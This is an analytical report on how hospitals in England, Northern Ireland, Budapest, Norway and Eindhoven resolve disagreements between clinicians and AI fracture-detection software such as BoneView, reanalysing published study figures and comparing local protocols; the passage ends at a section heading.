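A further scan might settle the question sooner. Mid Yorkshire wanted hospitals to wait for a formal report before accepting further imaging prompted by AI, to protect patients from unnecessary radiation. NICE replied that nobody could tell whether AI had influenced a clinician's request, and that clinicians often request scans before the report is available. IR(ME)R does require a qualified person to justify each exposure. For the woman with the sore wrist, the trust's rule would avoid a needless CT scan if the box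 was wrong but delay the diagnosis by days if it was right.

IR(ME)R requires a record of the clinical evaluation but does not specifically ask for the AI result or the reason for rejecting it. Clinical experts told NICE that radiology would have the AI result when writing the definitive report. So the reporter might see the AI's box on the scaphoid without knowing that the nurse practitioner had noticed it, or what she found when she pressed on the wrist. Without that information, the reporter could dismiss a subtle fracture.

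Poor notes can also allow a false alarm to persist. Suppose the patient returns the next day and a different clinician opens the marked copy before the formal report is ready. Without a note that a colleague examined the wrist and rejected the finding, the second clinician may treat the box as a diagnosis.

The patient is unlikely to find out about the disagreement unless someone tells her. NICE's experts said AI results would not appear in the NHS App, where patients can view their health records, and that hospitals would share the definitive report instead. NICE wants staff to tell patients that they use AI and explain its role, but it doesn't say whether they should tell a patient that the AI contradicted the person treating her. A patient who was told would know to come back if the pain continued.

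### Is the clinical risk really low?

NICE's argument has some force when the alternative is care without AI. Without the software, the nurse practitioner would have read the same X-ray as clear and sent the woman home to await the same report, so an ignored alert leaves the patient no worse off. If staff act on enough of the correct alerts, patients as a group should do better.

The software adds risk when it changes a correct decision, for instance when a clinician who has seen a scaphoid fracture defers to an AI result that shows no fracture. The definitive report should catch the mistake, but it may come too late. NICE's experts explained that if treatment for a broken wrist starts two weeks late, callus (the new bone that forms around a break) may have developed, and the patient would then need a different kind of surgery. They also said that a missed ankle fracture may need an operation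 as well as a brace or cast.

The committee used these examples to criticise its assessors' economic model, which assumed that people with a missed fracture would return after two to four weeks with no consequence except pain. It concluded that the model underestimated the harm of missing a fracture, and therefore the benefit of the software. But the same harm weakens the claim that a later report keeps the risk low, because the report can't reverse damage done to the bone before the error is corrected. Hospitals also can't count on the report, which was often wrong, late or missing in the English negligence claims.

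NICE thought the software was unlikely to increase mistaken referrals, because clinicians' specificity did not fall when they used it in the studies. But the radiographers' society reported anecdotal evidence to the contrary. One of its members described a trial of more than a year in which an audit found 15% false positives, especially on X-rays of hips and children, and about 5% false negatives. The emergency department decided not to keep the software.

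That audit is a single unpublished account, and it measured the software's errors rather than the decisions staff made with its help. But NICE's evidence is not strong either. In May 2026 NICE's external assessors published their full report, based on searches from mid-2024. They judged that the studies could not support even an approximate estimate of how accurate clinicians are when they use the software as intended. None of the studies measured patient outcomes. The assessors also noted that clinicians using AI still missed fractures, particularly the less obvious ones, which the software was supposed to help with most.

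"Low risk" is therefore a reasonable working judgement about average care, but it rests on weak evidence. It doesn't show that the risk is low for a particular patient when staff and software disagree. The committee discussed the need for local protocols in the same paragraph as the risk rating. A hospital that uses the software without a local protocol omits a safeguard that the experts considered necessary.

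### Whether anyone is measuring disagreements

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) sets out what the companies should find out during the two years. It proposes two studies, each of which would collect some of the information a hospital needs.

In the first, clinicians would read anonymised X-rays with and without AI, and researchers would compare their diagnoses with those of an expert panel or another reference standard. The researchers should record each disagreement and its likely reason. Ideally, they would also record the AI's diagnosis alone, to show whether the human or the software made the error. But nobody has to treat these patients based on the reading, so the study can't show how clinicians would handle a disagreement at night in a busy department.

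The plan's options for establishing the correct diagnosis in the study include an arbitration process for cases where the AI and an unaided clinician disagree. But NICE leaves hospitals to devise their own method for settling such disagreements in patient care.

The second study would follow real patients before and after a hospital introduces the software. It would count recalls, unnecessary fracture clinic referrals, and any injury or harm between the initial reading and the definitive report. The last of these would directly test the safety-net argument. However, the plan does not require researchers to link the harm to individual disagreements or to record how staff resolved them, so a hospital could learn that five patients were harmed while waiting for a report without learning whether the AI had marked any of their fractures.

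Outside these studies, NICE says only that companies "may want to" track the rate of disagreement over time to check for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because a fall could mean that the software had improved or that staff had stopped questioning it.

Staff who notice a problem have no obvious way to report it directly to NICE. When the radiographers' society asked whether clinicians could raise safety concerns with it, NICE pointed to the monitoring section of the plan, which instructs the companies to report new concerns. Hospitals can use the medicines and devices regulator's Yellow Card scheme to report harm from a device, but people outside the department may never learn of a disagreement that a colleague resolves safely.

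NICE has since renumbered the guidance from HTE20 to HTG739 but has not added to its instruction on protocols. According to the guidance's web page, the recommendations are unchanged and the last review was on 14 January 2025.

The Royal College of Radiologists goes further on measurement. Its *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises departments to track how often AI and humans disagree and to assess the effect on patients, which would give a hospital the local figures that the published studies can't supply. It also recommends training staff, ideally in simulations, to recognise when they should question or override the software. This training would prepare the nurse practitioner to reject a false alarm, but at 11 pm she would still need to know whom to call about an alert that she could neither accept nor dismiss.

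### Northern Ireland's region-wide rollout

Northern Ireland has introduced one product, BoneView, across its whole health service. *Nesbitt* (2025), a Department of Health announcement from November, reported that it was running in four of the five health trusts. Digital Health's *Northern Ireland deploys AI tool through Sectra to spot fractures* reports that it has now reached emergency departments and minor injury units in all five. The health service expects it to help staff there examine more than 300,000 bone X-rays a year. Its users include emergency doctors, nurse practitioners and staff who treat minor injuries, much the same group that NICE had in mind.

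Northern Ireland's health minister, Mike Nesbitt, said that the rate of missed fractures was falling significantly, but the Department of Health's announcement gives no figures. An emergency consultant described the AI as an assistive tool that should not replace a human. NICE and IR(ME)R apply the same principle (Northern Ireland has its own version of the regulations), but it does not settle what staff should do when they disagree with BoneView, and the announcement contains no rule for this.

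The trusts may well have internal instructions. If they don't, they could agree on some more easily than English hospitals could, because all five share one imaging archive and one fracture product. Northern Ireland could write a single regional protocol, but it would need to work both in a large emergency department and in a minor injury unit with no radiologist on site.

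## Budapest: radiologists free to ignore the AI

When Semmelweis University in Budapest introduced BoneView, it let radiologists choose whether to use the software when writing the definitive report. They did not have to open the AI result, respond to it or record that they had seen it. Gurabi and colleagues compared the radiologists' reports from before and after its introduction. With the software available, the radiologists still missed 57 fractures that it had detected.

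### Two short periods, three months apart

From 1 to 16 November 2023 the radiologists worked without BoneView, and the researchers ran it on the stored images afterwards. From 1 to 13 February 2024 the radiologists could use it if they wished. In both periods a trainee radiologist read each X-ray first and a specialist checked the reading. The researchers left out old, healed fractures, follow-up X-rays and patients with casts or metalwork, which left 955 patients in November and 959 in February.

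A musculoskeletal radiologist with nine years' experience decided which bones were really broken. The researchers counted each fracture and each examination without a fracture as one case, so a patient with three fractures contributed three cases. November had 1,174 cases (621 fractures and 553 clear examinations) and February had 1,143 (567 and 576). Doubtful results from either the radiologists or the software counted as positive.

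| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| BoneView, November | 87.8% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists without AI, November | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| BoneView, February | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Radiologists with optional AI, February | 89.9% | 96.7% |

The radiologists' sensitivity rose by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.615). Gurabi and colleagues' abstract reports a different benefit, that a fracture named by a radiologist was more likely to be real when AI was available, but only slightly (96.4%, up from 96.3%). When the researchers counted patients instead of fractures, the figure fell slightly, from 97.6% to 96.5%.

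BoneView's own sensitivity rose by nearly six points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008). Gurabi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm became more effective in routine clinical use. That is hard to accept, because whether radiologists look at the software's boxes doesn't affect where it draws them, and the paper names only one version, 2.6.0. The February fractures were probably easier to see, or the judge classified them a little differently. If they were easier to see, the radiologists should have improved even without AI, which makes their one-point gain even less impressive.

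### Why there were fewer disagreements

The radiologists and the software disagreed on 182 cases in November and 144 in February. Gurabi and colleagues read the drop as a sign that AI support makes diagnosis more consistent, but their counts suggest another explanation.

In November, BoneView detected 63 fractures that the radiologists missed, or 10.1% of all fractures. In February, when the radiologists could see its marks, it detected 57 that they missed, also 10.1%. That share should have fallen if they were regularly acting on correct marks. Disagreements did fall by 38. The number of fractures that only the radiologists found dropped from 71 to 37, which accounts for 34 of those 38, so the radiologists and the software agreed more often mainly because the software missed fewer fractures.

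The paper also gives two disagreement rates for February. The results section reports 12.6% (144 of 1,143 cases), while the discussion reports 14.4% and calls it a patient-level figure. The researchers may have got 14.4% by mistakenly dividing 144 by 999, the number of February patients before exclusions. The paper's statistical tests imply that the true patient-level rate was about 7%, with the radiologists and BoneView disagreeing on whether 68 of the 959 patients had any fracture.

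Counting cases and counting patients give such different figures because many disagreements were about one fracture among several. The test results imply that the radiologists found no fracture in 20 February patients who had one that BoneView detected. Unless those 20 had several fractures each, many of the 57 missed fractures were in patients whose report already named another fracture. Missing a second fracture is usually less dangerous than sending someone home with no diagnosis.

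### What happened to the 57 fractures

In their February reports, the radiologists named 510 of the 567 fractures, and BoneView detected all 57 that they missed. In principle, a radiologist who checked every box and accepted only the correct ones would have missed none.

The study can't show why this didn't happen, because nobody recorded when the radiologists used the software. A radiologist may never have opened the marked copy, or may have opened it and mistaken a real fracture for a false alarm. Only the trainee or only the specialist may have seen the box. In a patient with several fractures, the radiologist may have agreed with the box but left the smaller fracture out of the report.

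Radiologists may not have had a BoneView box to look at for some of the 57 fractures. In one passage, the paper describes the archive as sending X-rays directly to BoneView and receiving the results, but in another, radiologists choose which X-rays to submit. If radiologists had to submit them, the software may have detected some of these fractures only when the researchers ran it later, and the radiologist would have had no AI result to override.

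Gurabi and colleagues think the radiologists may have confirmed a fracture only when they were confident, and overridden the AI's more ambiguous marks. This is plausible, but the figures would be much the same if the radiologists had never looked at the AI result, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each problem. Better training in judging the marks would help radiologists who look at them but wrongly reject some, but not those who don't look.

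### Who was right

Gurabi and colleagues don't report how often the radiologists and the AI were each right when they disagreed. The following figures are calculated from the paper's published counts and percentages.

In February, 57 of the 144 disagreements were fractures that only BoneView detected, and 37 were fractures that only the radiologists detected. The other 50 were about cases without a fracture. Based on the specificity figures, BoneView raised 31 false alarms and the radiologists raised 19. These also add up to 50, so the two never raised the same false alarm.

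BoneView alone reported a fracture in 88 cases (57 real and 31 false), and the radiologists alone reported one in 56 (37 real and 19 false). BoneView was right in 76 of these 144 disagreements, counting the 57 real fractures that only it reported and the 19 false alarms that only the radiologists raised. The radiologists were right in the other 68.

BoneView and the radiologists disagreed 182 times in November. BoneView alone detected 63 fractures and the radiologists alone detected 71, which leaves 48 disagreements over false alarms. But BoneView raised 33 false alarms that month and the radiologists 21, which makes 54. The extra six must come from three false alarms that both raised, since these are counted in both totals but aren't disagreements. That leaves 30 false alarms from BoneView alone and 18 from the radiologists alone.

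| | November 2023, without AI | February 2024, optional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only BoneView reported a fracture | 93 | 88 |
| of these, real | 63 (68%) | 57 (65%) |
| Only the radiologist reported a fracture | 89 | 56 |
| of these, real | 71 (80%) | 37 (66%) |
| BoneView right | 81 | 76 |
| Radiologist right | 101 | 68 |

Each of three simple rules for settling the February disagreements would have harmed some patients. If the hospital had always sided with BoneView, it would have missed 37 fractures and accepted 31 false alarms. If it had always sided with the radiologist, it would have missed 57 fractures and accepted 19 false alarms. Treating every disputed case as a fracture would have caught all 94 real ones but added 50 false alarms.

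The better rule for settling disagreements also changed within three months, in the same hospital and with the same product. In November the radiologists were right in 101 disagreements and BoneView in 81. In February BoneView led by 76 to 68, a difference small enough to be chance. Counted by patient, the February result was a tie, with each side right about 34 of the 68 disputed patients.

BoneView found more fractures than the AI-assisted radiologists in February, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). At the patient level, its advantage in sensitivity was negligible (p = 0.871), and accuracy did not differ. These results fall well short of supporting Gurabi and colleagues' conclusion that the software often outperformed the radiologists in both sensitivity and accuracy.

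The Budapest proportions would probably not hold elsewhere, because about half of the cases there were fractures. If only a quarter had been, and both sides had made errors at their February rates, a fracture that only BoneView reported would have been real about 38% of the time instead of 65%, and one that only the radiologist reported about 40% instead of 66%. The radiologists would also have been right more often than the software overall, because BoneView raised more false alarms and these would have made up more of the disagreements. A hospital that counts all its limb X-rays, most of which may be clear, should expect figures closer to these.

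The reference standard adds some uncertainty too. One person set it without clinical information, and the paper mentions no routine CT scans to check it. An expert radiologist also reviewed the disagreements to refine the standard but, as in Valenciennes, the paper describes no similar review of the cases where BoneView and the radiologists agreed. A different expert might have reclassified a few of the disputed X-rays, and switching five from BoneView's favor to the radiologists' would erase BoneView's February lead.

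### What they disagreed about

According to Gurabi and colleagues, the disagreements most often arose from changes left by earlier surgery and from harmless variations in anatomy, such as extra bones. Their example of an extra bone is the *os subfibulare* of the man who kicked a stone, which had a smooth, complete outer layer, unlike the raw edge of a fresh break.

Some disagreements were about the number of fractures. When BoneView put a single box around the older woman's two breaks below the knee, the study counted one finding. If each fracture is counted separately, the software can "miss" a break that lies inside its box. Following the radiologist is easy in such a case because the leg is broken on either reading. Some of the 37 fractures that BoneView missed in February may be of this kind, but the paper doesn't report how many.

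Another patient, a 46-year-old woman, had a chronic bone infection in a finger that surgeons had once repaired with wires. BoneView marked the damaged area and correctly labelled it a "bone lesion". A clinician looking only for fractures could dismiss the mark as a false alarm, and a log with no category for other abnormalities would record it as one.

The study doesn't break the disagreements down by cause or body part, so hospitals and radiologists can't tell from it whether to trust BoneView more at the wrist than at the ankle.

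### What a record of use can show

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied different software, but it suggests what a log might have shown in Budapest. It followed radiologists in an American hospital system that uses AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. They could also accept or ignore the software. When it detected a clot, it displayed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area, and the supplier recorded whether the radiologist moved the pointer over it before signing the report.

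The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this:

| Share of alerts the radiologists hovered over | Share of positive AI results they rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19% |
| 18% | 12% |
| 26% | 9% |
| 45% | 19% |

The groups at the two ends rejected the same share of positive results, apparently for different reasons. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group mostly skipped the alerts ("passive bypass"), while the last examined the AI's evidence closely and found reasons to reject its results ("active vetting"). The override rate alone can't distinguish the two. In Budapest even the override rate is unknown, because a disagreement between the report and the software doesn't mean that anyone considered the AI result.

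Hovering is a crude measure, since a radiologist can notice an orange alert without moving the cursor over it. The study also had no independent expert to decide whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of the patients who had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected their alert, 31% had a clot that both the radiologist and the software reported the second time. This is only weak evidence of how many rejections were mistakes, because few patients had another scan and a new clot can form in a month.

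Radiologists also went from rejecting about 30% of positive AI results in the first year to 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking it. The Budapest figures for February cover less than two weeks, and the radiologists there might treat BoneView quite differently a year later.

The differences between radiologists are the most worrying finding for a hospital that makes the AI optional. Even after five years, some of the American radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results and others rejected almost none, so what happened to an alert depended partly on who was on duty.

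### Is optional use a mistake?

There are good reasons to let specialists ignore the software. In February the Budapest radiologists raised fewer false alarms than BoneView did, and a rule that pushed them to agree with it could have led them to raise more. Optional use also saves them from opening a second set of images when a leg is obviously broken.

People tend to ask for help when they are unsure. In the experiment reported in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, radiologists scoring the severity of lung disease on chest X-rays could request AI support, and did in 70% of cases. They asked more often when the disease was mild or moderate than when it was severe. The experiment was too small to show whether asking reduced their errors. But a radiologist who has overlooked a fracture often sees what looks like a healthy bone, and has no particular reason to ask about it. Radiologists are therefore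 least likely to consult optional software on such fractures, where it would help most.

Delay can also discourage people from using the software. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, a study of Radiobotics' fracture software in Danish emergency care, found that the analysis took eight minutes on average and suggests this could be the main barrier to use. The 56 staff who answered its survey, two-thirds of those invited, liked the software and relied heavily on it, yet the share of patients who needed a phone call after their visit did not change. In the American hospitals, the typical radiologist had already opened the scan before nearly every alert arrived. If a radiologist has already reached a decision, a late alert can help only if they are willing to reconsider.

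Leipzig's trainee surgeons were also free to disregard the software. They were right in 93.9% of cases on days when it was available and 91.1% on days when it was not. The software alone was right in 95.1% of all the study's cases. Deffaa and colleagues asked the trainees how confident they were when the patient went home, and their average confidence was the same with and without AI. As in Budapest, people with access to slightly more accurate software did not get its full benefit, although the differences here are small.

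Studies that make the AI result part of the reading tend to find larger gains. In *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs* (2023), trainee radiologists in Berlin checked the BoneView result after their own reading. Their sensitivity rose by 6.5 percentage points, and their specificity barely changed. *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (AuntMinnie, trade press, August 2026) describes a study in which RBfracture improved clinicians' sensitivity and seemed particularly useful to less experienced readers.

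Optional use may not explain the whole difference. The Berlin readers were trainees, who had more to gain from AI than the Budapest team, whose specialists verified every report. Gurabi and colleagues also cite a 2026 trial by Prucker and colleagues in which radiologists read X-rays with and without three AI products. With AI, the radiologists were faster and more confident but did not detect significantly more fractures.

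Gurabi and colleagues propose that future studies require radiologists to acknowledge or respond to the AI's suggestions. Even a choice between "agree" and "disagree" for each box would fill the biggest gap in their data, because the hospital would know which of the 57 fractures a radiologist had considered and rejected. If radiologists also gave a reason, such as "old fracture" or "extra bone", the hospital could see where the software tends to go wrong.

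Reviewing the disputed cases looks manageable. The 68 disputed patients in February come to about five a day. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a much larger review, in which software checked the reports of 25,104 chest X-rays and disagreed with 5,289 of them. An outside radiologist reviewed all the disagreements in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out. Fewer than 1% of the disagreements mattered, partly because the software flagged reports that were only vaguely worded. In Budapest, almost two-thirds of the fractures that only BoneView reported were real, so a reviewer there would have had far more reason to stay attentive.

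Requiring radiologists to respond also has risks. They may click "disagree" by habit, as people do with other computer warnings, which would leave the 57 fractures undiagnosed. They may also click "agree" because it feels safer than defending a refusal later, which would turn some of BoneView's 31 false alarms into false diagnoses.

Honest mistakes would also go uncorrected. A radiologist who believes a fracture is an old injury will answer "disagree" and sign the report. The study describes no process for sending a disputed X-ray to another reader before the report was final.

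## Bærum: radiographers who overrule the AI

At Bærum Hospital near Oslo, the radiographer who took the X-ray is the first to deal with a disagreement. They see BoneView's result within minutes and can act against it before the patient leaves. In January 2024, soon after the hospital introduced the software, its radiographers acted against the result before the patient left in 204 of 1,052 examinations. Kjetil Gundro Brurberg and colleagues published the count in the European Journal of Radiology in March 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* summarises it.

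### How the radiographer directs patients

Bærum belongs to Vestre Viken, a public hospital trust that serves about 500,000 people. The trust began using BoneView on 29 August 2023 and introduced it at the last sites in mid-December, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Vestre Viken improves the patient pathway for approximately 39,000 patients annually*. Before BoneView, a patient with a suspected fracture usually went back to the emergency department after the X-ray and waited, often for hours, for a radiologist to look at it.

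*Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine that replaced this. The researchers followed the project for four years and carried out 65 interviews. The radiographer sends the images to BoneView and gets a result in one to five minutes. Patients with a positive result go to orthopaedics, those with a negative result go home, and a radiologist assesses doubtful cases, as before. Radiologists still read every X-ray the following day.

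Some patients stay despite a negative AI result. The emergency doctor can ask to see them, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI boosts clinical workflow in Norwegian hospital group* (2024) reports, and anyone who may have an injury other than a fracture needs a consultation. The hospitals direct patients using both the AI result and the radiographer's assessment, according to Antonopoulos in the daily bulletin of a 2024 radiology conference.

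So the radiographer has some discretion over where the patient goes next, and a radiologist looks at doubtful results. But none of these accounts names a person for the radiographer to call when a solid box looks like a false alarm or a negative result looks wrong. Presumably a worried radiographer can send the patient back to the emergency department, where a doctor can examine the wrist but may be no better than the radiographer at reading the X-ray.

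### How often BoneView was wrong

BoneView produced 24 false negatives and 77 false positives at Bærum, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It had labelled about 44 of the false positives (57%) "doubtful". Excluding these raised specificity to 96% and left sensitivity unchanged.

A hospital could not achieve both of those figures by telling staff to ignore doubtful results. The calculation removes doubtful results only where there was no fracture, and a radiographer looking at a broken-line box doesn't know whether there is one. Ignoring every doubtful result would also discard any real fractures among them, which is why sensitivity fell in Gleamer's own tests when only solid boxes counted.

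Half of the false negatives were on X-rays of the knee and lower leg, which made up only 12% of the examinations. These X-rays were about seven times as likely as others to produce a false negative, and somewhat more likely to produce a false positive (18% of the total). Twelve false negatives are not many, and some may not have been missed fractures, because BoneView also detects dislocations, bone lesions and joint fluid. Of the 77 false positives, 21 were in these other categories.

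Brurberg and colleagues judged that only one of the 24 false negatives, a broken finger that needed treatment, could have delayed care and affected the patient. The other 23 presumably involved findings that could wait, or patients whom somebody kept for another reason. The study gives hospitals good reason to be wary of a negative result for the knee, although the one potentially harmful miss was in a finger.

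### The 204 overrides

The researchers compared the radiographers' decisions with the AI results:

| | AI result wrong | AI result correct |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographer overrode it | 28 | 176 |
| Radiographer let it stand | 57 | 789 |

This table contains 85 AI errors, but the 24 false negatives and 77 false positives add up to 101. The totals probably come from different sets of X-rays. At a sensitivity of 95%, 24 false negatives correspond to about 480 examinations with something to find, and at a specificity of 90%, 77 false positives correspond to about 770 with nothing to find. The total is roughly 1,250 examinations, whereas the table covers 1,050. The researchers may have had a usable record of the radiographer's decision for only some of the X-rays on which they tested the software.

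The radiographers overrode 33% of the AI's wrong results and 18% of its correct ones. If they had overridden the same number of results at random, they would have caught about 17 of the 85 errors instead of 28. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.001), so they had some ability to tell wrong results from correct ones.

When radiographers overrode BoneView, its result was correct 86% of the time. This is partly because BoneView was right in 92% of all cases, so there were far more correct results to override than wrong ones. For half of the overrides to be right, the radiographers could have overridden at most 28 of the 965 correct results, or 3%. Overrides were still informative, because BoneView was wrong in 14% of the cases that radiographers overrode and 7% of those they let stand.

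AuntMinnieEurope does not define "override", but the term cannot always have meant replacing the AI's answer with the opposite one. If it had, the radiographers would have corrected 28 errors and introduced 176. Together with the 57 errors they let stand, they would have been wrong in 233 of 1,050 cases (22%). BoneView alone was wrong in 8%, and the study found that radiographers using the AI did better than the AI alone.

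AuntMinnieEurope reports that the overrides also changed almost 20% of treatment pathways, which matches the share of overrides, 204 of 1,052 (19%). So the researchers seem to have counted an override whenever the radiographer sent a patient somewhere other than the AI result suggested. If so, the software and the radiographer can both be right. For example, BoneView may correctly report no fracture in a finger when the patient has a torn tendon and needs a doctor, or correctly mark a bone lesion that a family doctor can follow up.

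Some of the 176 overrides of correct AI results were therefore probably good decisions about patients. Others may have kept people waiting for a doctor they didn't need, or sent home someone with a fracture. To tell them apart, the hospital would need to know whether each override was of a positive or a negative result, and why the radiographer made it.

The 57 uncorrected errors also vary in importance. If the 85 errors are among the 101, at most 24 of the 57 can be false negatives, so at least 33 were false positives. A patient with a false positive generally sees a doctor, who can examine the limb, and a radiologist also looks at the image if the result was only doubtful. A patient with a missed fracture may go home and wait for the next day's reading.

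### Authority in one direction

Another Norwegian trust has put the radiographer's authority in writing. Sykehuset i Vestfold's *Akutt røntgenundersøkelse. Arbeidsflyt og pasientlogistikk med kunstig intelligens*, a procedure last revised in March 2026, covers the same software. Its main rules for fractures depend on the result and the time of day:

| BoneView result | 08:00 to 21:00 | 21:00 to 08:00 |
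|---|---|---|
| Positive | Injury clinic | Emergency centre |
| Doubtful | Injury clinic | Home |
| Negative | Home | Home |
| Negative, but the radiographer sees or suspects a fracture | Injury clinic | Emergency centre |

The last row settles a disagreement that English guidance leaves open. A radiographer who distrusts a negative result can keep the patient on suspicion alone, without proving the software wrong or finding a radiologist. The radiographer can also keep someone who seems to need a doctor for any other reason, and then telephones a nurse at the injury clinic.

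The procedure sends children with a possible elbow fracture to the clinic or emergency centre even if neither the radiographer nor BoneView detects one. The same applies to patients with a possible scaphoid fracture or an injured thumb. (If the injury is more than 48 hours old, staff check with the nurse first.) The invented warehouse worker with the sore wrist would therefore see someone at 11 pm whether or not the software had drawn a box. The knee is not on this list, although it accounted for a large share of the false negatives at Bærum. A trust that kept local figures by body part could use them to adjust its list.

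The handling of doubtful results is harder to defend. A patient whose X-ray has the same broken-line box goes to the clinic at 8 pm but home at 10 pm, presumably because the clinic has closed. By the earlier calculation from Gleamer's test results, about one in five of these patients would have a fracture. The procedure reduces the risk by giving doubtful X-rays priority for reporting, but it sets no deadline beyond "as soon as there is an opportunity". If the reporter finds a fracture that the AI missed, a nurse calls the patient back.

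There is no matching exception for a positive fracture result. Sykehuset i Vestfold warns that BoneView can mistake old fractures and children's growth plates for new breaks, yet a radiographer who recognises such a mistake must still send the patient on. This limit is cautious, since keeping a patient unnecessarily usually means a wait, while sending one home wrongly can delay treatment. But it gives up some of the benefit reported at Bærum, where Brurberg and colleagues credit radiographers with sending home more of the people who did not need treatment and keeping more of those who did.

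Vestfold's radiographers must also record any disagreement with the AI result in the referral notes. Radiologists add false positives and false negatives to a separate worklist, which three named staff members check regularly. Neither Milan nor Budapest kept such records, and these two simple steps would have resolved several of the questions that remain about both hospitals.

Radiographers have less authority in Bergen. Helse Bergen's *Arbeidsflyt for bruk av Boneview KI beslutningsstøtte for skjelettundersøkelser ved mobil røntgentjeneste*, from June 2026, covers a mobile X-ray service for nursing homes. The radiographer passes the AI result to the treating doctor if the doctor wants it, and the doctor decides how to use it. The radiologist's report is final, and it often comes the same day but sometimes a few days later. This suits a nursing home, where the patient already has a doctor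 and isn't sitting in a waiting room. In an emergency department, it would bring back much of the wait that Vestre Viken wanted to remove.

### Faster for patients, not for radiologists

Vestre Viken bought the software mainly to free up radiologists' time, but that did not happen. Line Tveiten, the radiographer who led its introduction, told Antonopoulos that total reading time had fallen slightly or not at all. This is unsurprising, since radiologists still read every image. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* also concludes that the trust missed this aim, and adds that the imaging department bore most of the cost while the emergency department and the patients got most of the benefit.

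Those benefits look substantial. By December 2024 the software had analysed X-rays from 35,000 patients. Radiographers had sent 8,500 of them straight home, which saved 250 days of waiting in total, or about 40 minutes per patient. Philips' customer story *How Vestre Viken Hospital Trust is empowering precision care* (2026) reports later totals of 74,000 patients, 594 days of waiting saved and 13,800 emergency consultations avoided. Philips sells the platform that BoneView runs on at the trust.

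The trust did not introduce BoneView as a study, and Tveiten said it measured the effects afterwards. The figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Severinsen and colleagues, 50% to 60% of patients have a negative result and radiographers send most of them home without a wait. But the 8,500 who left this way are only 24% of the 35,000, which is fewer than half of the patients with a negative result. The 35,000 may include many people who would never have waited in an emergency department. Doctors' requests and radiographers' overrides could explain some of the remaining difference.

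Some of the work has moved to other staff. A radiographer may handle 60 X-rays in a shift, so a delay of two to five minutes for each adds up to two to five hours, although other work can continue in the meantime. In *Implementering av kommersiell KI* (2025), a presentation on the same project, Severinsen points out that orthopaedists have to deal with more false positives.

The radiologists gained flexibility because they could leave most fractures until the next day and concentrate on complex cases. Having a radiologist read the images later also makes it easier to justify letting radiographers send patients home. Severinsen and colleagues describe the consequences of a missed fracture as low if the radiologist finds it and the hospital recalls the patient a day later. That is reasonable for many fractures, but only if the radiologist reads the images on time. Philips says this happens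 within the next available shift, while Antonopoulos reports that radiologists sign off examinations as their schedules allow, which could mean a longer wait.

### Depending on the radiographer

There is a good case for letting radiographers settle these disagreements. The radiographer has just positioned the limb, can see where it hurts and knows whether the patient moved or a ring hid part of the bone. If one view is unclear, the radiographer can take another, which may resolve the doubt. A radiographer is also present whenever the department takes X-rays, while many hospitals don't always have a radiologist there. A hospital in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, sends disagreements to a radiologist instead, so it needs to have one available.

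The weakness is that the decision depends on the skill of whoever is on duty. AuntMinnieEurope gives only totals for Bærum, so a few radiographers may have made most of the useful overrides. The American radiologists who used software to look for blood clots differed widely in how often they rejected its results, and radiographers new to this responsibility probably vary at least as much.

Vestre Viken prepared its radiologists more carefully than its radiographers. Radiologists helped choose and test the software, though only a few had time. The trust tested BoneView on 1,600 images at the first hospital. The reported results compare it with radiologists and show that it raised their sensitivity from 93% to 98%. The radiographers became the main users, but Severinsen and colleagues found that nobody had consulted them beforehand. Some complained that they had more responsibility but no extra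 training or pay.

Many radiographers still welcomed the new role. Tveiten told Philips that they were proud of it and had set up a scoreboard to compete with the AI. They could learn from comparing their own reading with the software's if they commit to an answer first and later find out what the radiologist decided. Without the radiologist's answer, they would know that they had disagreed with BoneView but not who was right. Severinsen lists the small amount of training needed as an advantage, but a little training is more likely to be enough for operating the software than for recognising a fracture it has missed.

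Radiographers' confidence may matter as much as their skill. In the editorial *Artificial intelligence and radiographer preliminary image evaluation*, Rainey (2024) notes that some radiographers are reluctant to give a first opinion on X-rays because they lack confidence and have heavy workloads. AI might make them more confident, but radiographers who doubt their own readings may also find it harder to contradict the software. Severinsen and colleagues heard concerns that staff would come to trust BoneView more than themselves. In some of the 57 uncorrected errors at Bærum, the radiographer could have had doubts but not acted on them.

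The radiographers in the January 2024 figures had used the software for five months at most. They may have improved since then, or may now override it less often because it is usually right. A hospital could find out by repeating the count every year, using notes like those Vestfold requires.

The answer will matter more if radiologists stop checking every image. Severinsen and colleagues describe a possible future in which radiographers discharge some patients without a radiologist's oversight. Philips reports that Vestre Viken plans for AI to handle up to 20% of all imaging examinations autonomously by 2030, under radiologists' supervision. At Bærum, radiographers failed to catch two-thirds of the AI's errors. If no radiologist read those X-rays later, a fracture that both the AI and the radiographer had missed would probably be found only when the patient came back in pain.

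## Eindhoven: calling a radiologist when the two readings differ

At the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, the radiographer and the AI each assess the X-ray, and if they differ or there is doubt, the radiographer consults a radiologist straight away. If they agree, the radiographer can skip that call in certain situations. Milan's orthopaedists had no such option at night, and published accounts of Bærum don't mention one. If the radiographer and the AI both miss a fracture, their readings agree, so nobody calls a radiologist.

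### What the hospital has reported

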